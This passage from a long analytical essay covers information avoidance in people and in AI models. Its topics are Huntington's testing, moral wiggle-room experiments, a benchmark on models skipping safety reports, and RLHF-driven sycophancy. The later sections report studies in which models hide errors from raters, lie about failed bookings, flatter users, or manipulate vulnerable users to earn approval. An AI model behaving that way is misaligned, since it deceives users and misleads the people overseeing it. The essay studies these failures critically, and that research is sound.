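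The review also gives reasons for doubt. A concave utility function predicts far more avoidance than researchers observe, and people sometimes pay for information they can't use. People also respond inconsistently to rising risk. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor, but people at risk of Huntington's are more likely to take the test as signs appear.

### When the disease affects awareness

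Huntington's damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) argue in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* that this may explain some of the optimism that Oster and colleagues attribute to hope. Patients underrate their own difficulties but judge other people's accurately. In one study of people who already knew they carried the variant, half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first.

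This explanation fits one finding better than optimal expectations does. The share of participants who reported no risk at all was highest among those with the most visible signs. In Oster and colleagues' optimal expectations model, that share cannot grow as the true risk rises, because false hope then does more harm.

The objection applies only to people who carry the variant, and mainly to those whose brains the disease has begun to affect. It can't explain why people without the variant decline the test, or why people avoid tests for diseases that leave awareness intact. Oster and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which 20% of participants didn't collect their HIV results even though the researcher would have paid them to.

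But it does weaken the case for preferring optimal expectations to Kőszegi's model, because that case rests on untested people having false beliefs. The average participant was 42, and a symptom-free person in their early forties has about a 37% chance of carrying the variant, so an estimate of 40% is not optimistic for them. They should also plan for health if wrongly planning for health is as bad as wrongly planning for illness. The people whose beliefs are most clearly false have marked signs, and the disease may have impaired their awareness. The low testing rate is good evidence that people want to avoid bad news, but weaker evidence that they deceive themselves.

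Evidence from HIV testing also casts doubt on the model's assumption that a test ends false hope. The 2011 draft reports that about 70% of people in one study said they had little or no chance of having the virus two years after learning they were HIV-positive. If people can return to a comforting belief after a test, they have less need to refuse the test.

### Treatment and timing

*Huntington's disease*, a 2024 clinical primer, reports that under 20% of symptom-free people at risk in the UK request the test, mainly because no treatment alters the disease. British insurers may ask for the result when someone wants more than £500,000 of cover, and it can also reveal something about relatives who chose not to know. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* reports that people who decline the test also cite worry about the effect on children.

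More people take genetic tests when they can act on the result medically. Oster and colleagues cite testing rates of about 60% for breast and ovarian cancer among people with a family history, and 40% for colon cancer. In one study of the breast and ovarian cancer test, 27% of women who tested positive had their ovaries removed as a precaution, compared with 2% of those who tested negative. These diseases differ from Huntington's in other ways, including how likely a carrier is to fall ill, so medical options may not explain the whole difference in testing rates.

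Schünemann, Strulik and Trimborn (2020), in *Anticipation of Deteriorating Health and Information Avoidance*, reproduce the contrast in a model of ageing they fitted to health data. A 20-year-old in the model would give up about $130,000, or five years' wages, to avoid the Huntington test. A woman on an average wage takes the breast and ovarian cancer test and pays for treatment if she needs it. A woman whose wage is too low to afford treatment avoids the cancer test, even if the test costs almost nothing.

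A treatment for Huntington's would show whether its testing rate can rise in the same way. In September 2025, uniQure announced that 12 patients on a high dose of its gene therapy AMT-130 had declined 75% less over three years than similar untreated patients. Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntington's breakthrough* (2025) reported hopes that more people at risk would now take the test. But the trial was small, and the untreated patients were not part of it. CureHD (2026) also quotes a US Food and Drug Administration official who said that slowing a gradual decline is harder to prove than a visible improvement.

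Many people who decline the test are putting it off. In one study, 30% of participants who acknowledged symptoms had taken it, and in another, 75% of people who noticed symptoms while untested later did so. By then the result can serve as proof for a disability claim, and people who already accept that they are ill no longer need to avoid the test to preserve hope. Waiting also lets people change their minds, which they can't do after hearing the result. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, a Slovak survey, found that at-risk people were afraid of receiving "irreversible information". But by the time symptoms show that they have the disease, people have usually made their decisions about education and children.

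### An agent that scores its own expectations

An artificial agent would need an unusual objective to have this motive. Suppose Rob has booked Alice a room that she is equally likely to love (worth 1) or hate (worth 0). He can ask her whether she likes it, and if she hates it, he can exchange it for a room worth 0.1. The table shows his average score under four objectives.

| What Rob's objective scores | Don't ask | Ask |
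|---|---|---|
| The room's value to Alice | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The value he expects it to have, if his beliefs are accurate | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The square root of that expected value | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| The value he expects, if he can assume she loves it until he asks | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Rob asks under the first two objectives and stays silent under the others. Under the third, he feels the dread that Kőszegi describes. The fourth is an extreme form of the hope that Brunnermeier and Parker describe, and it places no weight on what actually happens to Alice.

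A designer could create the fourth objective by accident. Alice's satisfaction may be slow or hard to measure, so the designer might reward Rob for his own running estimate of it. If that estimate is too high and asking Alice a question would correct it, asking lowers his reward. If the reward instead depends on how Alice's stay turns out, Rob gains nothing from keeping his estimate too high, and her complaint is useful to him because he can still change the room.

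## People and AI models that can skip checking for harm

People who turn down the Huntington's test avoid news about their own future. People also avoid finding out how their choices affect others, even when the information is free and would change what they choose. Economists have studied this since 2007 with a game in which players split money with a stranger. A 2026 benchmark tests whether AI models skip safety checks for similar reasons, and other recent studies measure how often models ask users about unclear requests.

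### A button that shows who loses

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and an anonymous partner $1. Option B gave each of them $5. When choosers could see all four amounts, 74% took B, giving up $1 so that the partner got $4 more.

In a second condition, choosers saw only their own payments. A coin toss decided whether the partner's payments were as above or swapped, so that A gave the partner $5 and B gave $1. Choosers knew this and could click a button to see which version applied. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without clicking. When A did hurt the partner, only 37% of choosers took B, half the rate among people who were shown both players' payments from the start. Dana and colleagues call the excuse that uncertainty provides "moral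 wiggle room."

Anyone who doesn't click should take A, because the partner gets $3 on average either way and the chooser gets a dollar more. The value of clicking depends on why someone would take B if they knew the facts. Here are three made-up choosers:

| What the chooser cares about | Choice on learning that A hurts the partner | Value without looking | Value of looking first |
|---|---|---|---|
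| Only their own money | A | 6 | 6 |
| The partner's money too, at half the weight of their own | B | 7.5 | 8 |
| Their own money, and not knowingly hurting anyone, which they count as a loss of $2 | B | 6 | 5.5 |

The second and third choosers both take B if someone tells them the facts, but the second gains 0.5 by clicking and the third loses 0.5. The third violates the assumption in Good's theorem that beliefs have no value of their own, because hurting the partner by taking A lowers this person's utility by $2 only if they know about it.

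If everyone were like the first two choosers, the 74% who take B when they see everything would all have a reason to click the button, and at most 26% would not click it. In fact 44% did not click, which these two kinds of chooser cannot explain.

People may be avoiding the effort of a click or the short wait it causes. In a replication also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) replaced the button with two folders, one that showed the partner's payments and one that hid them. Choosers had to open one or the other, so both took the same effort and time. Even so, 53% opened the folder that hid the payments, and all of them took A. When A hurt the partner, 22% took B, compared with 78% among people who saw everything. Only 27 people made choices, so the percentages are rough, but effort and delay can't account for a difference that large.

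### How much of it is an excuse

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice affected someone else. Having the option to avoid it lowered the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, from about 55% to 39%.

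Grossman and Hua found that the share of choosers who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies of the original game. In one of those studies, far fewer stayed ignorant when they had to pick between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when they would see the partner's payments unless they opted out.

To test whether some participants had skipped the information just because they weren't paying attention, Vu and colleagues compared people who had chosen to learn the facts with people whom the experimenters had told. Those who had chosen to learn them were 7 percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice. If people had skipped the information at random, the two groups would have been equally generous. Linh Vu, writing for SPSP, concludes that some of those who stayed ignorant did so at least partly because they wanted an excuse to be selfish.

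This comparison shows that inattention can't fully explain the gap. Indifference alone seems able to produce it, although Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, by Vu and Margarita Leib, says it wouldn't. The first chooser in the table gains nothing by clicking, so even the slightest effort is reason enough not to. If selfish people skip the button because they don't care what it shows, the people who click will be more generous than average, even if nobody needs an excuse.

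Indifference alone wouldn't reduce generosity, since the people who skipped would have been selfish anyway. But a mixture of indifference and inattention could produce both results. If 60% of people look and 62% of those are generous, then about 37% of all participants look and are generous. Since 55% are generous when told, the other 18% of participants who would be generous must be among those who didn't look. So about a third of the people who would be generous if told stayed ignorant, compared with about half of the selfish ones. This would happen if a third of all participants weren't paying attention and a quarter of the remaining selfish people didn't bother to click.

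*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports a better test, in which 878 people faced several versions of the choice over about ten days. In some versions the choosers' own money wasn't at stake, so they had no selfish choice to excuse.

| Who could receive the money | Plausible reasons to stay ignorant | Share who stayed ignorant |
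|---|---|---|
| The chooser or a charity | Wanting an excuse, disliking hard choices, inattention | 22.5% |
| Two charities, with one option fairer and the other giving more in total | Disliking hard choices, inattention | 20.4% |
| Two charities, with one option plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% |

People stayed ignorant almost as often when they had nothing to gain. Of the decisions to stay ignorant in the first version, 41% came from people who did so only in that version, which is consistent with wanting an excuse. Another 33% came from people who stayed ignorant in all three versions, and 19% from people who did so only in the two versions with a hard choice. Some of the people behind the 41% were selfish even when they could see everything, so they may not have needed an excuse. Excluding them lowers the share consistent with excuse-seeking to 21%.

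These figures are approximate, because tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of choice, and their participants stayed ignorant much less often than usual. But the figures suggest that excuse-seeking explains only a minority of skipped checks, even in a game that seems to encourage it.

### AI models that can read a safety report

A language model may have no self-image to protect. Hua (2026) registered a study, *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, in which a language model plays the original game to see whether it behaves the same way. No results had been posted when the registration was last updated in April.

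In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tests a related choice with a benchmark called SAFE. The prompt gives the model a role, such as a clinical director about to launch an AI system for emergency triage. The model can inspect a safety report or skip it and launch immediately. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that later fails loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. If the model inspects the report, it reads the findings and then decides whether to halt, launch anyway, or launch with a partial fix.

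The scenarios cover five fields and vary in four ways:

- The chance that the report contains a problem is 10%, 40% or 70%.
- The typical problem has one of four levels of severity, from a mislabelled setting that affects nobody to bias against a protected group.
- Inspecting costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or else triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project.
- The evidence is a report that the model can simply request, a report that may or may not be in the project's records, or a set of background records that may contain something relevant.

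Tafveez ran each of the resulting 900 scenarios five times with each of four models. The table shows how often the models inspected when they could simply request the report.

| Model | Overall | Negligible problems | Severe problems | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
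| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The severity of the possible harm had a much larger effect on inspection than its probability. Inspection also fell as it became more expensive, except for Opus 4.8, which nearly always inspected. In their explanations, all four models almost always weighed expected gains against losses, so their weak response to probability seems odd.

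### When skipping is sensible

Suppose every problem would make the launch fail, and the report always reveals it. If $p$ is the chance of a problem, launching without looking is worth $100(1-p)-150p$. A model that looks launches only if there is no problem, so it gets $100(1-p)-c$, where $c$ is the price of looking. The value of looking first is the difference:

$$150p-c.$$

Looking therefore pays when $p$ is greater than $c/150$. At a price of 60 points, the break-even probability is exactly 40%.

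| Price of inspecting | 10% chance of a problem | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | +60 | +105 |
| 10 | +5 | +50 | +95 |
| 30 | −15 | +30 | +75 |
| 60 | −45 | 0 | +45 |

A model that maximised points would inspect at two of the four prices when the chance of a problem is 10%, and at all four when it is 70%, so its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points. The rates for GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and o3 rose by only 13 to 21 percentage points.

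But a mislabelled setting wouldn't make a launch fail. Let $q$ be the chance that a problem causes failure if the model launches anyway. A model that knows about the problem expects $100-250q$ from launching, so it should halt only if $q$ is above 40%. Ignoring partial fixes, the value of looking becomes

$$p\,\max(0,\;250q-100)-c.$$

If $q$ is below 40%, the report can't change the decision, so inspecting has no value however likely a problem is. If the two milder kinds of problem never cause failure and the two more serious kinds always do, the ideal inspection rate rises by only 25 percentage points as the chance of a problem goes from 10% to 70%, which is close to what the three models did. SAFE's prompts don't state $q$, so the models had to guess it, and their weak response to the chance of a problem may not be much of a mistake.

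On the same assumption, a model that maximised points would inspect in between 38% and 54% of the scenarios with a numerical price, depending on what it does when inspecting makes no difference to its points. o3's overall rate is closer to this range than Opus 4.8's is, because Opus 4.8 often paid for reports about negligible problems. A designer might still prefer Opus 4.8's habit, because outside a benchmark nobody can promise that the problems in an unread report are negligible.

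Tafveez also changed one detail at a time in scenarios where a model had skipped the check. The models checked in 91–100% of these cases when checking was made free, and in 79–100% when the possible problem was made more severe. Raising the problem's probability to 70% changed 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's, 30% of Sonnet 4.6's and 66% of Opus 4.8's. The same objection applies here, because the models mostly skipped the check when the problem was minor, and probability shouldn't matter much in those cases.

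The models' reactions to how the evidence was presented are harder to defend. Tafveez took cases where the models had declined to look through background records and told the models instead that a named report might exist. This changed 48–80% of the decisions, although the odds, stakes and price stayed the same. The models' explanations mentioned the change only 20–68% of the time, so a model's stated reasons may not reveal why it skipped a check.

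### Duties that come with knowing

If models avoid evidence for the same reason some people do, they should look less often when a bad finding would oblige them to act. Tafveez tested this in 50 scenarios by separately varying how burdensome it was to look and the duties that a bad finding would create.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking is free and creates no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
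| Looking is free, but the model must fix any problem it finds, which may delay or cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Looking costs 60 points and creates no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The price of checking had the largest effect. The duty deterred o3 and, slightly, Sonnet 4.6, mainly because the project could be delayed or cancelled. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the mention of delay and cancellation, o3's rate of checking recovered to 86% and Sonnet 4.6's to 96%.

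That threat gives a model that maximizes only points good reason not to look. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a harmless problem, and finding it would cancel the project. Launching without looking is worth 100 points, while looking first is worth 60 on average, even if the check itself doesn't reduce the score. Good's theorem doesn't apply because looking takes away the option of launching anyway, just as asking Alice took away Rob's option to book. A company could remove this incentive by applying the same rule whether or not the agent looked, for example by requiring the check before every launch.

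In some conditions, a duty made the models check more often, whereas someone looking for wiggle room would check less often. When checking cost 60 points, adding the duty and the threat of cancellation raised GPT-5.5's rate of checking from 33% to 55% and Opus 4.8's from 72% to 96%. In the main experiment, the warning about a mandatory review led every model except o3 to check almost every time. Tafveez suggests that the language of obligation may make an optional check seem like part of the procedure.

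None of the models' explanations for skipping the check described ignorance as useful. This is weak evidence about their motives, because the explanations also left out other factors that changed their decisions.

When the models looked and found a medium or severe problem, they halted in 88–100% of cases. Opus 4.8 inspected most often and halted in every case where it should have. Its overall halt rate was the lowest, at 53%, but it also read many reports about trivial problems, where halting would have been wrong. Tafveez concludes from Opus 4.8's high inspection rate and low halt rate that seeking evidence and being cautious with it are separate traits, but this comparison is misleading because it includes the trivial cases.

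SAFE's scenarios are simple and artificial. A single prompt states the odds, the stakes and the price, and offers the check as an option, but an agent at work would have to notice that something needed checking. The four models come from two companies, and newer models have since replaced most of them. A bigger limitation for value learning is that the report only covers whether a launch will fail. The points fix the objective in advance, so nothing the model could read would change what it should pursue.

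### Whether models ask users what they want

Studies of incomplete requests come closer to value learning, because the missing evidence is about what the user wants. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office work, with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task and Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%, after they had done much of the work by guessing what the user wanted.

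The models may often recognise that a request is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer them. They are even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous. The paper attributes this to training that rewards accurate answers and gives little or no reward for admitting uncertainty.

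Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a question. If the model has a 20% chance of guessing what the user meant, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and asking scores 0, even if the user's reply would have made a correct answer certain. A model trained this way could learn to guess even if it has no preference for staying ignorant.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of missing information. They removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the constraints (such as which files the agent may open) in 48 computer tasks. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), in 20,160 runs. The table shows the versions with information removed.

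| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Finished it within the constraints | Estimated share within the constraints if agents that asked had received full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents received no replies to their questions. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness under full instructions. Since no run succeeded when the constraints were missing, the 3.2% suggests that agents asked questions in about 4% of those runs. A similar calculation suggests that they asked in roughly 30% or more of the runs where the goal was missing.

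So the agents asked much more often when they needed an answer to finish the task than when an answer would only have restricted how they did it. This resembles the chooser who takes the $6 without pressing the button, although the agents may have had no sign that a prohibition was missing, as they would with a missing goal. The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test because the agents could see that some restriction might apply. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked in those versions either.

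How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. A low asking rate is poor evidence about what a model is trying to achieve, because changing the software around it can change the rate so much.

Asking more often doesn't necessarily help. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. Another AI played 44 users, such as retired people and busy managers, who made each request in their own words and could answer up to five questions. The agents met 44% of the original requirements on average with these requests, compared with 69% when they received the original instructions. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of those questions were about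 a requirement the user had left out.

Li and colleagues then made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. Its average completion on the users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, so the extra questions didn't help. When it received the original instructions for tasks such as sending an email, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with new constraints but the scoring still followed the original instructions. An agent could therefore lose points by doing what the user had just asked.

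Failing to ask was also a fairly small part of the problem. Of the cases where a user's wording led to a lower score, only 17% were due entirely to requirements the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent worked on what the user had said and got at least some of it wrong. The users were simulated, and real people might leave out different things. Still, these results suggest that an agent can fail to give people what they want without avoiding any evidence about it.

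Training can improve both how often models ask questions and what they ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worth asking. In one test, the agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. When clear instructions were included, it correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of cases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask for missing information that is relevant to a software task and that the user is likely to know. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

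Some deployed agents already ask fairly often. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's data, the company's coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than users interrupted it. The data don't show how often it should have asked but didn't. Measuring that would require knowing what each user had left unsaid.

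## Language models trained on their users' approval

Companies that run chatbots collect ratings from users, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may train their models to earn better ones. This training rewards a model both for doing the task better and for making the user think it did. One common result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong.

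### From a rating to a training target

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has a language model write several answers to each request, and people say which of two answers they prefer. The developer then fits a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

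$$P(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this process, which is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

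Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user 60% of the time, so the reward model scores agreement about 0.41 higher.

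| Strength of training, $\beta$ | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore make a model agree almost every time, but the result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed 1% of the time, training at a strength of 5 would raise this to only 7%.

Light training can also have the opposite effect from heavy training. Suppose the model has five equally common ways of agreeing. Raters prefer each of four to a correction 55% of the time, but prefer the fifth, crude flattery, only 5% of the time. On average, agreement scores lower than correction, so light training makes the model agree less, and a developer who checked it only then would conclude that sycophancy was falling. But at a strength of 10, the crude flattery has almost disappeared, and the odds of agreement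 are about six times their starting value.

None of this requires the model to be uncertain about its objective, or to represent an objective at all. The child in the gridworld picked a parent by comparing what each answer would let it earn. A language model in training just produces varied answers, and the training algorithm makes the highly rated ones more likely. If flattery gets better ratings, the model will flatter more, even if it never predicts a rating or plans to influence anyone. Some models may also learn to plan this way, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether a given model has.

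Good's theorem does not apply to a language model trained on its users' approval, because the model never decides whether to look at evidence. If we treat the users' ratings as defining the model's objective, the learning rule is riggable, since the model's answers affect the ratings.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater may also approve of bad work because they can't see what is wrong with it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this using an assistant that installs CUDA, the graphics software from the earlier logging example. The assistant can send error messages where the rater won't see them. If the log has no entry about CUDA, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

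Suppose a working installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because it is harder to fix. The table compares two situations. In the first, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, the installation works one time in ten, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

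| What the assistant does | True value, first situation | Value to the rater | True value, second situation | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −4.3 |

In the first situation, showing errors is best, but hiding them gets the best rating. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the second, the assistant should skip the installation, but silence looks so suspicious that the assistant gets a better rating if it tries, probably fails, and shows the error. They call this overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a better impression. A PhD student does the same when they spend a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week and leave no time to discuss what to do next.

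Lang and colleagues assume that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. They prove that a policy that gets the best possible ratings but isn't truly the best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, when compared with a policy that is truly the best but doesn't get the best possible ratings. Making raters more suspicious therefore isn't a complete solution, because it can replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

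*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of problem with real people who had little time. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the other, people had ten minutes to judge a program. The paper compared ratings of the same models before and after RLHF.

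| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly any more accurate after training. On the story questions, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

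But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the story experiments and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories at all, so training could only reward a model for sounding right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

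The story results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. In practice, raters often lack information, but the model usually has it and can earn approval by being correct. The programming result is harder to dismiss because most of its prompts were complete. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general argument that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already done so in deployed systems.

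### A model that treats a few users differently

A model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on most of them. It knows much more about a user who rates their own conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from such users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

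In each round, the model held many conversations and the simulated users rated them. The researchers then trained the model to make the best-rated sixteenth more likely and the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

| Type of conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drinking or theft | To encourage it |
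| Help with a booking | Saying that a booking had worked when it had failed out of the user's sight | To lie about the booking or discourage the user from making it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Getting the user to try it, since the simulated user then enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

At the start, the model rarely did anything harmful, except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same pattern occurred in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

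The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings, so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by one point from a user in the 2% and lowers it by one point from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96, but encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 0.02. Making vulnerable users rarer therefore reduces the reward for exploiting them but doesn't remove it, as long as the model can recognise them. In most runs, the background notes described these users as gullible, but the result didn't depend on this.

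Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix in data from ordinary safety training, which did little even when it made up 75% of the total. The other was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, which was to talk users out of booking. It might ask, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

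Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores often barely changed after training, and they were no worse than before when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model continued to encourage harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This reasoning could be evidence of a plan to manipulate, but it could equally be a justification for a habit the model already had, because training had rewarded only the replies and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

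These experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and describe the advice task as unrealistic. The training conversations had only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

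OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the many already used in ChatGPT's training, such as those for being correct, safe and helpful. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

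The company had tested the model before release, but its tests missed the problem or it gave their warnings too little weight:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, the ratings and usage data suggested that people liked the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

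The user trial was a poor check on this kind of failure because one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating that the update had added to training. If training teaches a model to please users instead of helping them, the change will look like an improvement on that measure.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to expert testers even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback.

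This is the clearest real example in this area, but OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. Neither account includes results from training the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

### How much the ratings are to blame

Shapira and colleagues later measured how often reward models favour agreeing with the user over correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the responses with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement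 became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that training on preferences plays only a secondary role in sycophancy. It examined three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. It also points out that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions, although developers benefit when a sycophantic model keeps people engaged. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found sycophancy in models without preference training, and a later attempt that didn't find it in such models from OpenAI.

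These findings are compatible with the formula above, in which training increases an existing tendency. They also suggest that a developer who stopped using ratings would still have to deal with some sycophancy.

People also seem to like sycophantic models, at least at first. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. Participants were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people had more trust in a sycophantic model's abilities and morals.

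A good rating from these people may accurately reflect that they enjoyed the conversation. More careful raters could catch a hidden installation error, but they wouldn't settle how much that enjoyment should count relative to the quality of the advice.

### Whose preferences should count

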